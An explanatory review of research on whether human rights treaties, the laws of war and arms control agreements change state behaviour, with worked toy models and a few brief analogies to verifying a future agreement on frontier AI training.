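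Unlike foreign investors, most victims also lack the right to take a government to binding arbitration. Europe and the Americas have regional human rights courts, but the United Nations treaties rely mainly on committees that collect information and criticize governments. Most of the research concerns three of these treaties: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, and the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). If these treaties change what governments do, most of the pressure probably has to come from inside the country.

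### Using a treaty at home

OpenGlobalRights' *The twilight of human rights law* argues that decades of human rights treaties have failed to make governments protect those rights. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, a reply to the legal scholar Eric Posner, accepts that outsiders rarely enforce the treaties but argues that he overlooks how citizens can use them. For example, opponents of the Pinochet dictatorship in Chile rallied around the civil and political rights covenant, and women's groups in Colombia used the women's convention to win more attention for reproductive health care.

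Nepal is an example of how this can work in court. It ratified the women's convention in 1991, and a 1990 law gave treaties priority over conflicting domestic law. But many judges did not know what their country had promised. In a 1994 case on equal property rights, they cited social norms in ruling against the woman who had brought it. A local organization called Pro Public then challenged discriminatory laws in court and taught judges about the convention. Gahagan's *Breaking Barriers* reports that the same judges later ruled for women in a case about recruitment at the national airline.

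Such cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how often it works. In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons argued that this depends on the political system. People organize when they value a right they do not yet have and believe they can win it. Suppose the burden of a campaign, in time and risk, is 20 for a group, which will start one only if its expected gain is higher. Suppose also that a treaty raises the chance of success everywhere.

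| | Value of winning | Chance without treaty | Chance with treaty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 20 | 50% | 60% | 10, rising to 12 |
| Country in transition | 80 | 20% | 30% | 16, rising to 24 |
| Stable autocracy | 100 | 2% | 4% | 2, rising to 4 |

Only the group in the transitional country starts a campaign because of the treaty. The group in the democracy has too little left to win, and the group in the autocracy still has almost no chance of success.

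### Early studies found no improvement

Chilton and Posner divide the research into three phases. In the first, researchers found either no effect or a harmful one. Linda Camp Keith (1999) studied the civil and political rights covenant in 178 countries from 1976 to 1993. Ratification did not improve any of her four measures, two from Freedom House, one from US State Department reports and one from Amnesty International reports.

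Oona Hathaway (2002) examined the major human rights treaties in 166 countries over about forty years. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several whose ratification seemed to be associated with worse ones.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found in data on government repression from 1976 to 1999 that ratifying the six major United Nations human rights treaties did not predict better treatment of citizens. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, yet abuses there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that many governments ratify as window dressing because the treaty committees have no power of enforcement. Ratification can also worsen abuses, since a government that has just earned credit for joining may face less pressure from abroad.

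They also found a benefit, which they attribute to activists rather than to ratification itself. Activists can use even an empty promise to press the government, and countries with stronger ties to international civil society tended to have better human rights practices. They call this the "paradox of empty promises". But the civil society result has its own selection problem, because activists can work more easily in countries that are already becoming freer.

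Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks criticized Hathaway's study in a 2003 article, *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*. According to Chilton and Posner, criticism of this research has mostly concerned selection and data quality. Selection can make a harmless treaty look harmful, and so can better information. For example, a government that joins a treaty may let in foreign observers, who may then report abuses that nobody recorded before.

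### Gains under certain conditions

In the second phase, researchers asked where treaties might work instead of looking for one average effect. Simmons studied thirteen human rights treaties and found that seven were associated with better practices. The gains were largely confined to transitional countries, which she defined as countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies throughout the post-war period.

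This fits her theory, but selection is hard to rule out in these countries. New governments often ratify treaties while already making reforms of their own, so a researcher could find the largest "treaty effects" in transitional countries even if the treaties did nothing.

Other studies found gains that depended on a government's domestic constraints or abilities:

- Yonatan Lupu (2015) found that ratifying the civil and political rights covenant went with better practices where more actors in the legislature could veto government policy.
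- Wade Cole (2013) found gains among ratifying countries whose bureaucracies were better able to carry out policy.
- Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter (2013) argued that the torture convention encourages protest, which leaders may answer with repression, but also makes lawsuits more likely, which discourages it. They found better protection of rights under leaders who were secure in office and no effect under insecure ones.

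In another article, Lupu studied what information domestic courts need to enforce human rights agreements. A newspaper can easily prove that the government closed it, but torture usually happens in secret and the victim may be the only willing witness. An agreement on frontier AI would face a similar problem if only a company's own staff knew what it was training.

A treaty's effect also seems to depend on its subject. Daniel Hill (2010) found that the women's convention improved women's political and social rights but not their economic rights. Gary Reinbold reviews this literature in *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* and reports that studies generally find benefits from the women's convention, no effect from the civil and political rights covenant, and harm from the torture convention.

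Von Stein studied the Minimum Age Convention, which restricts child labor, in 139 countries over 30 years and found that democracies that ratified it had less of the labor it prohibits. This is hard to interpret because countries that already comply may be more likely to ratify, as an article about the study on Good Authority, a political science website, illustrates. When Canada joined, its labor minister told businesses not to worry because the country had virtually no child labor. India, where child labor was common, was refusing to ratify at the time.

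Conditional findings also carry a risk of false positives. If a treaty has no effect and a researcher tests ten independent conditions at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one will be significant is about 40 percent. Chilton and Posner raise this problem about the whole second phase, since researchers could choose among many treaties, outcomes and groups of countries. A sensible theory makes a result more credible, but it's usually easy to think of one after seeing the result.

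### Monitors that became stricter

The third phase concerned the data. Most measures of repression come from scoring the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The monitors who write these reports now have better sources, so they hear about more abuses. They also classify as torture some acts that their predecessors might not have mentioned in 1975.

Suppose a government tortured 100 prisoners in 1980 and 60 in 2000. Monitors learned of 30 percent of the cases in 1980 and 80 percent in 2000, so they recorded 30 cases in the first year and 48 in the second. Torture fell by 40 percent, but recorded torture rose by 60 percent. If the government ratified the torture convention in 1990, someone comparing the two records would infer that the convention had made torture more common.

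Christopher Fariss built a statistical model to correct for this and applied it to treaties in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017). The model treats a country's true respect for rights as something that nobody observes directly but that thirteen measures reflect imperfectly. In simplified form, a country gets a score of at least k on one of these measures if

θ(i,t) + e > c(k,t)

where θ is country i's true respect for rights in year t, e is random error, and c is the standard the country must meet for that score. If monitors become stricter, c rises, and a country needs to behave better to keep the same score.

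From the monitoring reports alone, Fariss could not tell whether a falling score meant a lower θ or a higher c. He therefore added records of extreme events, such as genocides, political executions and mass killings by governments. Historians and other researchers compile many of these records long after the events, and he assumed that the standard for including an event stays the same over time. If the records show fewer atrocities but the scores from the annual reports do not improve, the model's estimate of c rises, indicating that the monitors have become stricter.

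The corrected scores show that respect for human rights has improved. They also show that ratifying treaties such as the torture convention is associated with greater respect for rights, whereas in the uncorrected data, countries that had ratified appeared more likely to abuse rights than those that had not. Fariss reports that the positive relationship holds across several measures of repression and several statistical models.

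David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 to how Fariss had specified the model and to its extrapolation from limited data. The correction does depend heavily on a small amount of evidence. All the event records concern killings or other extreme repression, which most countries don't experience in a given year. The records provide little direct evidence about beatings in police stations, and a government can stop massacres while torturing as many prisoners as before. Fariss replied in the same journal with an article on how to validate such models, and his corrected scores still correlated positively with ratification. But even a model that fits the data well cannot prove that killings and torture have followed the same trend.

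Monitors have quite plausibly become stricter, which weakens the early claim that treaties make repression worse. This is much weaker evidence that treaties help. Most ratifications came late in the period, so ratification tends to look harmful if scores get worse over time and helpful if they improve. Fariss's correction changes the direction of the trend, and that alone could reverse the sign of the estimated treaty effect. Chilton and Posner note that researchers in this phase were mainly trying to measure repression and did not try to isolate the effect of ratifying.

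Year fixed effects correct much of this problem because they remove any tightening of standards that is the same for every country. They don't correct the bias that arises if monitors become stricter with treaty members than with other countries, which might happen if activists pay more attention to governments that have made a promise.

### Random ratification dates

Chilton and Posner tested whether long-term trends could explain the positive findings. They first plotted human rights scores for the ten years before and after countries ratified the covenant, the torture convention and the women's convention. On Fariss's scores, countries that ratified the covenant or the torture convention had been improving for years before, and ratification did not seem to speed up the improvement.

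Governments sometimes change their behavior to prepare for joining a treaty, so improvement before ratification could still be an effect of the treaty. But the worldwide improvement in Fariss's scores began in the 1970s, so preparation for the torture convention, which states adopted in 1984, cannot explain how it began.

They then estimated the effect of ratification for seven pairs of treaty and outcome. For the covenant and the torture convention, the outcomes were Fariss's scores and an older measure. For the women's convention, they were women's economic, social and political rights. The first two rows of the table are simple baselines, and the other five adjust in different ways for differences between countries or changes over time.

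| Model | Significant positive results, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Ratification alone | 5 |
| Adding income, population and democracy | 4 |
| Also adding the previous year's score | 3 |
| Country and year fixed effects instead | 1 |
| Fixed effects plus a separate trend for each country | 1 |
| Year-to-year changes only | 0 |
| Combined effect over five years | 0 |

Only five of the 35 results in the last five rows were positive and significant at the 10 percent level, and no treaty had a consistently positive effect. Five is slightly more than the two or so positive results expected by chance, but the tests share data, so false positives can cluster. The model based on yearly changes was unlikely to detect much, because a country ratifies a treaty only once and new laws take time to work.

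A placebo test of the five positive results gave each country a random ratification year but kept the number of ratifications in each year the same as in reality. For example, if nine countries ratified the women's convention in 1994, the test assigned that year to nine countries chosen at random. This was repeated 1,000 times, and the resulting estimates were compared with the real ones. Four of the five real estimates were no more extreme than those that random dates often produced. The fifth, for the women's convention and women's political rights, fell within the most extreme 10 percent of the random results but not the most extreme 5 percent.

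This test shows whether a result could easily be noise, given how slowly both treaties and human rights change, but it cannot rule out selection. If governments ratify the women's convention just as they are about to let more women into politics, the real estimate will stand out from the random ones even if the convention has no effect.

A count of significant results also does not show how precise the estimates are. Controlling for democracy could hide part of a real effect, because the covenant could reduce repression by making a country more democratic.

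Chilton and Posner acknowledge that they did not rerun particular studies, that their control variables were basic, and that their graphs would miss effects that took more than ten years to appear. Most importantly, they did not test whether treaties work only under certain conditions. A treaty that helps only some countries may have an average effect too small to detect. Their results are strong evidence against a large average effect, but they don't refute Simmons.

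They offer two other reasons for doubt. First, more studies find benefits from the women's convention than from the covenant, although the covenant is easier to study. Countries joined the covenant over several decades, but nearly all joined the women's convention within a few years, so studies of the convention mostly compare women's rights before and after the 1980s. Second, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that countries whose constitutions prohibit torture do not torture less, and a government should find it easier to ignore a treaty than its own constitution.

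### New evidence on the women's convention

Gahagan's recent study examines women's economic rights, for which earlier researchers had found no benefit from the convention. They used a score that combines laws with practice, draws largely on State Department reports and starts in 1981, the year the convention entered into force. Gahagan instead used World Bank data that cover laws restricting women's work in 190 economies and go back to 1971.

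The method combines matching with difference-in-differences. It matches each country that ratifies with others that had the same ratification history until then, similar outcomes and similar other characteristics, and then compares how their outcomes change. Ratification made it modestly more likely that women faced no legal barriers to employment. It also reduced the informal economy, meaning legal work that people hide from the authorities, by nearly half a percentage point of GDP. Gahagan attributes this reduction to women moving into registered jobs once the law allowed it.

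The first result is more convincing than the second. Laws are easy to observe, the convention requires governments to change them, and the data cover the years before ratification. Some of the measured effect could still come from reforms that governments had already planned. The informal economy is much harder to measure because people conceal it.

Nepal also fits the explanation poorly. Gahagan reports that its informal economy had shrunk by 1.73 percentage points by 1994, three years after ratification. Judges were still ruling against women without regard to the convention at that time. The court victory at the airline came in 2001, so the litigation described earlier did not cause the decline.

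### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

In the 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimated effects of any treaty. According to the university's announcement, *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), the estimates showed worse human rights practices, more child labor and no improvement in health. In the same announcement, Mathieu Poirier suggested that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

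That could explain why repressive governments join, but not why joining would increase child labor. It also fits this convention less well than most. All but one of the 193 members of the United Nations have ratified it, so joining earns a government little special credit. The exception is the United States, and one rich country cannot serve as the counterfactual for the rest of the world.

The remaining difference between countries is when they joined. About a third joined in 1990, another third in 1991 or 1992, and the rest later. Reinbold used synthetic control to compare 43 countries that joined in 1990 with weighted averages of 21 that joined after 1992, all with fairly high child mortality. Over the first three years, joining was associated with vaccination rates about 4 to 5 percent higher and one or two fewer child deaths per 1,000 births. The vaccination increase was statistically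 significant for four of the five vaccines, but the fall in mortality could have been due to chance.

In the late 1980s, the early members fully vaccinated an average of 51 percent of their infants against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with 69 percent in the later group. Reinbold matched countries on their average rates from 1985 to 1989, which doesn't account for whether those rates were already rising. A country that had risen from 41 to 61 percent would have the same average as one that had stayed at 51, but its rate would be more likely to keep rising. The United Nations had begun a worldwide vaccination campaign in 1985, so many poor countries may already have been improving quickly. In his simpler regressions, which controlled for earlier vaccination rates, the estimated benefits were smaller and not statistically significant.

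Tait, Parnia and colleagues (2020), in *Did the UN convention on the rights of the child reduce child mortality?*, gave up on finding a comparison group. Instead, they projected the earlier trend in child mortality forward for each group of countries and compared the projection with mortality after ratification. Mortality fell faster than projected in most groups. The difference was under 5 deaths per 1,000 births in rich countries and under 15 in poor ones.

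This method counts anything else that sped up the decline in child mortality from about 1990 as an effect of the convention. The first countries ratified the convention that year, and the World Summit for Children took place in the same year. Because the data include no non-members, researchers cannot separate the effects of events that reached all countries at about the same time.

The evidence of harm has the same weakness, and others. Down To Earth reports that one harmful finding was a drop in human rights ratings from Amnesty International. Countries joined in the 1990s, and if Amnesty was becoming stricter at the time, their ratings would have fallen even if their conduct stayed the same. In Reinbold's study, the early members were also poorer than the later ones, and poor countries tend to have more child labor. Data on child labor are sparse before the 1990s, and Simmons interpolated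 many of the missing values in hers. Reinbold knew of only one earlier study, by Simmons, that had estimated this convention's effects separately from those of other treaties. The evidence is far too weak to show that the convention harmed children. The evidence that joining early raised vaccination rates is slightly better, but the same result could have appeared if the early members were already catching up.

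## The laws of war and reciprocity between enemies

The laws of war are the treaties that limit how armies fight, mainly the Hague and Geneva Conventions. No outside authority can force two states at war to obey them. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) argues that they can still work through reciprocity, meaning each side holds back because the other can retaliate in kind. A government has little to fear from other governments when it tortures its own citizens, but if it tortures enemy prisoners, the enemy can do the same to the prisoners it holds.

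### When restraint pays

Suppose two armies both have poison gas. The first to use it gains 3 in that month, because the enemy is unprepared. From the next month on, the enemy uses gas as well, and each side is worse off by 1 a month than if neither had used it. If the chance that the war lasts another month is always p, the army that starts can expect p/(1 − p) further months of gas. Holding back is the better choice when

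3 < p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the army expects nine more months of gas and a loss of 9, so it holds back. With p = 0.5, it expects one more month and a loss of 1, so it attacks. Restraint should therefore be weakest when a war is about to end. It also fails when the enemy cannot retaliate, because the army then has no later loss to fear.

Accidents cause a different problem, because people in a hospital hit by a stray shell rarely believe it was a mistake. Suppose each of two armies has a 5 percent chance every month of an accident that looks deliberate, and each retaliates for every apparent violation. The chance of a year without retaliation is then 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. An army that ignores apparent violations avoids retaliating for accidents, but its enemy can then pass off deliberate attacks as accidents.

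Soldiers also break rules that their governments want to keep. In the Pacific, some Japanese soldiers raised white flags to lure Americans into the open and kill them. Americans responded by ignoring white flags and no longer taking prisoners. Once soldiers on both sides expect treachery, each is safest shooting first, even if both governments would prefer to take prisoners. Training and courts-martial can help, but only if officers learn of violations and are willing to punish them.

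Morrow thinks a treaty helps by defining violations before a war starts and by letting states signal through ratification that they intend to comply. But violations are hard to define. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of projectiles and claimed it had not broken the rule. Britain and France responded with gas cylinders of their own, and in February 1916 France became the first to fire gas shells, which the declaration explicitly prohibited.

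### A dataset of wartime conduct

Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, introduced a dataset on wars between states in the twentieth century, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Each observation describes how one state treated one enemy on one subject, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. They dropped enemies that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and merged states whose troops fought under one command.

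They covered the eight subjects in the table below and declarations of war, which Morrow analyzed separately. They used histories and news reports to rate how serious and frequent the violations were, whether the authorities had ordered them, how clearly they broke the law, and how good the evidence was. They applied the most recent treaty standards to all the wars, so they could also rate states that were not legally bound by them at the time.

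Morrow combined the seriousness and frequency of violations into four levels of compliance. Of 947 rated observations, 41 percent showed full compliance, meaning no reported violations, and 32 percent showed high compliance, meaning only minor violations or infrequent major ones. Another 21 percent showed low compliance, meaning frequent major violations, and 6 percent showed noncompliance, meaning that the state largely ignored the rule.

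The table, calculated from Morrow's totals, counts pairs of enemies. It lists the subjects from best to worst average compliance in his statistical analysis.

| Subject | Pairs | Neither side broke the rules | One side did | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 79 | 14 | 9 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 13 | 6 | 15 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
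| Aerial bombing | 80 | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 1 | 3 | 29 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 2 | 17 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 6 | 17 | 62 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 2 | 9 | 79 |

The ranking matches how easily individuals can break the rules on their own. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, and at sea a ship's captain usually makes the decision. But any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

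The ranking depends partly on how Morrow and Jo handled gaps in the sources. If nobody reported the use of gas, they recorded full compliance, and they assumed any state could have produced chemical weapons. If they found nothing about how one side treated civilians, prisoners or the wounded, they assumed infrequent major violations, because even disciplined armies commit some. Morrow reports similar patterns when he drops the assumed ratings. Still, a state that never had any use for gas probably counts as one that obeyed the ban.

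When states did use chemical weapons, the use was one-sided in 14 of 23 pairs. Japan used gas extensively against China from 1937, when China had none to answer with. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas to stop Iranian advances, although both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Iran answered later and on a much smaller scale. (A later treaty also requires states to destroy their stockpiles.)

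### Do enemies answer in kind?

Both sides had the same level of compliance in 54 percent of the pairs. Based on Morrow's totals, the figure would be about 33 percent if enemies' behavior were unrelated. The association is clear, but it could have causes other than reciprocity. For example, two enemies may both avoid gas because it is of little use to them, or both kill civilians because they are fighting in cities.

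Morrow therefore controlled for the subject, the intensity of the war and the balance of power, among other things. Because each side influences the other, he also used an instrumental variable for the enemy's conduct. States still behaved worse when their enemies did. But each rating covers a whole war, so the ratings cannot show which side was reacting to the other.

The exceptions fit reciprocity quite well. In 16 of the 533 pairs, one side complied fully while the other often committed major violations. In most of these cases, the compliant side had little ability to retaliate. Ethiopia, for example, had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935. Morrow counts only seven cases of deliberate restraint, nearly all involving wounded enemies.

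He also looked at when states first broke the rules. The daily risk that a state would commit its first violation fell by more than half within a month of fighting and to an eighth of its original level within a year. He expected this, since a state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule has no reason to wait. But the risk would also fall if some states were more willing to comply than others from the start. If half of them break a rule in the first week and the rest never would, the risk drops to zero after a week even though no state has become more willing to comply.

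The evidence for a danger at the end of a war is weaker. Morrow's model predicted that when violations started late, the winning side would usually be responsible, because it could use them to force a surrender. He found nine cases of serious violations that began after at least a year of war. The violator was not clearly winning in any of them, and in five the fighting favored neither side.

States seem to respond quickly to an enemy's violations. Morrow estimates a chance of almost five in six that a state will commit its own first violation within five days of the enemy's, and of 95 percent within a month. These estimates look too high, because in 121 of the 398 pairs with any violations, only one side committed any. A quick second violation also need not be retaliation, since two armies may start abusing civilians in the same week because they have reached the same town.

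When states did retaliate, they seem to have broken rules on the same subject as the original violation. For instance, Morrow found no regular pattern of states bombing cities in response to the abuse of prisoners. States can therefore stop following one rule and still follow others.

### What ratification changed

Ratification makes almost no difference in the raw data. States complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 percent when they had not. One reason is that states have ratified treaties on some subjects more often than on others. The next table adds the two enemies' compliance levels, so 2 means both complied fully and 8 means neither complied at all. The numbers of pairs are in brackets.

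| | Neither had ratified | Both had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing | 3.21 (119) | 2.84 (104) |
| Civilians, prisoners, wounded, cultural property | 5.09 (47) | 4.40 (157) |
| All subjects | 3.74 (166) | 3.78 (261) |

Pairs of states that had ratified behaved better within each group of subjects but no better overall, because most of their cases concern the subjects on which all states behave worst.

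The advantage for gas, ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing is weaker than it looks, though. No treaty on aerial bombing ever entered into force, so all 80 bombing pairs are among those that had not ratified. The other 39 pairs that had not ratified average about 2.84, the same as the pairs that had. Bombing does not affect the comparison for civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, but the mix of subjects may still matter there because the main convention on civilians dates only from 1949.

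The average was worst, at 4.23, in wars where only one side had ratified. Morrow takes this as a sign that one side's restraint does not lead its enemy to show restraint too.

In his regressions, which do control for the subject, joint ratification had no separate effect on compliance, but it made states respond more strongly to each other. Compared with cases in which neither side had ratified, the response to an enemy's violations was 26 percent stronger for democracies and 43 percent stronger for other states. Morrow argues that the threat of a stronger response deters violations, and estimates that full compliance was somewhat more likely under joint ratification. *Order within Anarchy*, the book that grew out of these draft chapters, also links joint ratification to both better compliance and stronger reciprocity.

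Morrow's earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification did not change the behavior of nondemocracies. In the later chapters, democracies that had not ratified had the worst compliance record. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of that poor record, because democracies carried out most of the century's large bombing campaigns.

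These differences are not necessarily treaty effects. Morrow regards ratification as a signal of what a state intends to do, which is close to von Stein's argument that treaties screen governments. Even if ratifying a treaty doesn't change a state's own behavior, it could change its enemy's by giving the enemy a reason to expect decent treatment and offer it in return. To separate these effects, researchers would need wars in which states with the same intentions had ratified different treaties, and there are too few wars for that.

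### Why another study found no effect

In 2006 Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined the deliberate killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states. They also found no such evidence for democracies that had joined, or for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty. States killed significantly more civilians when they fought wars of attrition, fought guerrillas, had expansive war aims or were in long wars. They argue that states kill civilians to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's economy.

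The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Valentino and his colleagues counted civilian deaths, while Morrow averaged compliance across eight subjects, and compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians. A treaty could restrain the use of gas without protecting civilians. The studies also use different scales. A state that deliberately kills 60,000 civilians instead of 100,000 would probably get the same rating from Morrow, but the improvement would show up in a count of deaths.

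Valentino and his colleagues recorded one total for each state or coalition in a war, and divided the world wars into major fronts. Their results held when they left out the world wars. Morrow has many more observations because he records one for each enemy and each subject. A single German decision about submarines can therefore appear several times, so the amount of independent evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of observations.

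The most important difference between the studies is what they compare. Valentino and his colleagues asked whether treaty members killed fewer civilians on average, while Morrow mainly asked whether treaty members reacted more strongly to what the enemy did. The invented figures below show how many violations a state commits in a war.

| | Enemy complies | Enemy violates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
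| No treaty | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both have ratified | 10 | 90 | 50 |

If half of all enemies comply with or without a treaty, comparing average compliance shows no treaty effect, while a study of reciprocity finds a very large one. Both results are correct. But the treaty helps victims only if it also makes enemies more likely to comply, and Morrow's evidence for this is much weaker than his evidence that enemies behave alike.

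The null result is compatible with a moderate treaty effect, which would be easy to miss because wars between states are rare and their death tolls vary enormously. A study that controls for the choice of strategy may also miss part of an effect, because it would not count the lives saved if a convention discouraged a government from choosing a siege.

Research on civilian deaths also gives less reason to trust democracies. Alexander Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?* covers the same years and finds that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. This is compatible with Morrow's finding that democracies keep the treaties they have ratified, because a government can respect the prisoner conventions and still bomb cities. According to the Lieber Institute's *Quantifying Compliance*, some researchers now think regime type matters only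 in combination with a state's war aims.

### Prisoners, allies and rebels

Both sides broke the rules on prisoners in 62 of Morrow's 85 pairs. Reciprocity ought to protect prisoners well, since each side usually holds some of the other's soldiers, but neither side can inspect the other's prison camps, which lie behind enemy lines. Japan had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but in 1942, under pressure from the United States and its allies, it promised to apply the convention with any necessary changes. It did not come close to doing so, and its enemies could not check directly.

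Sometimes a government also sees no benefit in reciprocity. Morrow dates Germany's first violations against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day it invaded, and concludes that Germany had clearly decided humane treatment was not in its interest. Later research links severe abuse of prisoners, much like the killing of civilians, to long wars of attrition and attempts to annex territory. It also finds that democracies abuse prisoners less severely, with notable exceptions.

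When the victim cannot retaliate, another state might. Appel and Prorok (2018) tested whether pressure from third parties discourages a state from killing civilians, again using wars from 1900 to 2003, and found strong support for this. These third parties are the state's allies and trading partners, which can withdraw something it needs. But states that care about civilians may also choose partners that do. Appel and Prorok tried to account for this by controlling for similarities between partners, such as whether both were democracies, but these controls cannot capture every reason why like-minded states form alliances.

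Reciprocity is even harder to sustain in civil wars. Rebel groups cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions, so joint ratification is impossible, and a government may treat captured rebels as criminals. Hyeran Jo and Catarina Thomson studied access to detainees in civil conflicts from 1991 to 2006. They argued that governments and rebels that seek legitimacy have more reason to let the Red Cross visit their detainees. The organization Geneva Call asks armed groups to make their own commitments on landmines, child soldiers and sexual violence. In both cases the pressure comes largely from an audience whose support the group wants, and less from fear of retaliation.

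Treaties seem to matter most in war when violations are visible and require an order from the top, and when the enemy can retaliate in kind. Central control lets a government prevent violations but also organize them. Morrow found low compliance or noncompliance in 58 percent of cases where the state had probably or certainly ordered the violations, compared with 33 percent where individuals had acted on their own.

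A limit on training frontier AI would resemble the gas ban in that a large training run needs a decision by a company's management. But rivals might not see the run, just as the Allies could not see into Japanese camps. And rivals could retaliate in kind only by training a similar system themselves, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

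## Arms control, inspection and weapons bans

Arms control treaties limit which weapons states may own, make or sell, mostly in peacetime, whereas the laws of war limit how armies use their weapons. An arms control treaty may succeed only in part, because governments give up the weapon it covers but buy a different one, or because small states obey it while the largest military powers stay out.

Researchers have little data for testing any of this. There are few agreements, and some of the most important bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, which leaves no comparable non-members. Governments also hide the behavior that researchers want to measure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed the extent of its nuclear weapons program from the United States, although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibited such a program. A researcher compiling a dataset in 1989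 might well have recorded Iraq as compliant.

### Why states rarely agree to inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, mostly without agreed limits, when rivals could save money by arming less together. They argue that inspectors with enough access to verify a state's compliance might also learn how to attack it. For example, a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles also shows where its defenses are weak. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere.

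In their model, one state could arm secretly while another watches. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a failed round. S is the joint saving from the agreement, the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is the gain from having the new weapon compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

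With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the temptation is 8, and the watching state must detect at least 33 percent of failed attempts. If the first state could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the temptation would be 18, and the watching state would have to detect at least 88 percent.

Inspections also have an upper limit, beyond which they reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that limit is 50 percent detection, a level between 33 and 50 percent works for the slower state, but no level works for the faster one. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

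Coe and Vaynman compare these predictions with three periods:

- Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.
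- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Civilian factories and conscripts could quickly serve a military purpose, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.
- In the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, so it needed inspectors. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on more limited access, and the United States devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted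 ones.

These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the inspection problem caused. Officials who dislike an agreement can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to oppose it. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader between the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, and his government may have come to see inspections as safe because it wanted a treaty.

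Still, the documents from several governments make the argument convincing, and it complicates measuring treaty effects. If states only agree to limit weapons they can easily monitor, existing treaties will have better compliance records than a new treaty on a harder subject would. Coe and Vaynman expect limiting cyber weapons to be harder than limiting warships, because cyber weapons are not large physical objects and closely resemble civilian technology. Limits on AI would face the same difficulty.

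They expect agreement to be easier when sensors improve, when both societies are open, or when a third party inspects and reveals only whether a state has complied. But both sides must trust the third party, and Iraq had good reason to distrust its inspectors.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they receive access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody is using their civilian facilities to make weapons (SWP, *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, 2026). The five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise to negotiate on disarmament.

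The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's record looks good, but most of its 191 parties probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. More than 20 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since the treaty entered into force, and SWP, a German research institute, counts only India, Pakistan and North Korea among them as having such weapons today. India and Pakistan never joined. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, and no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

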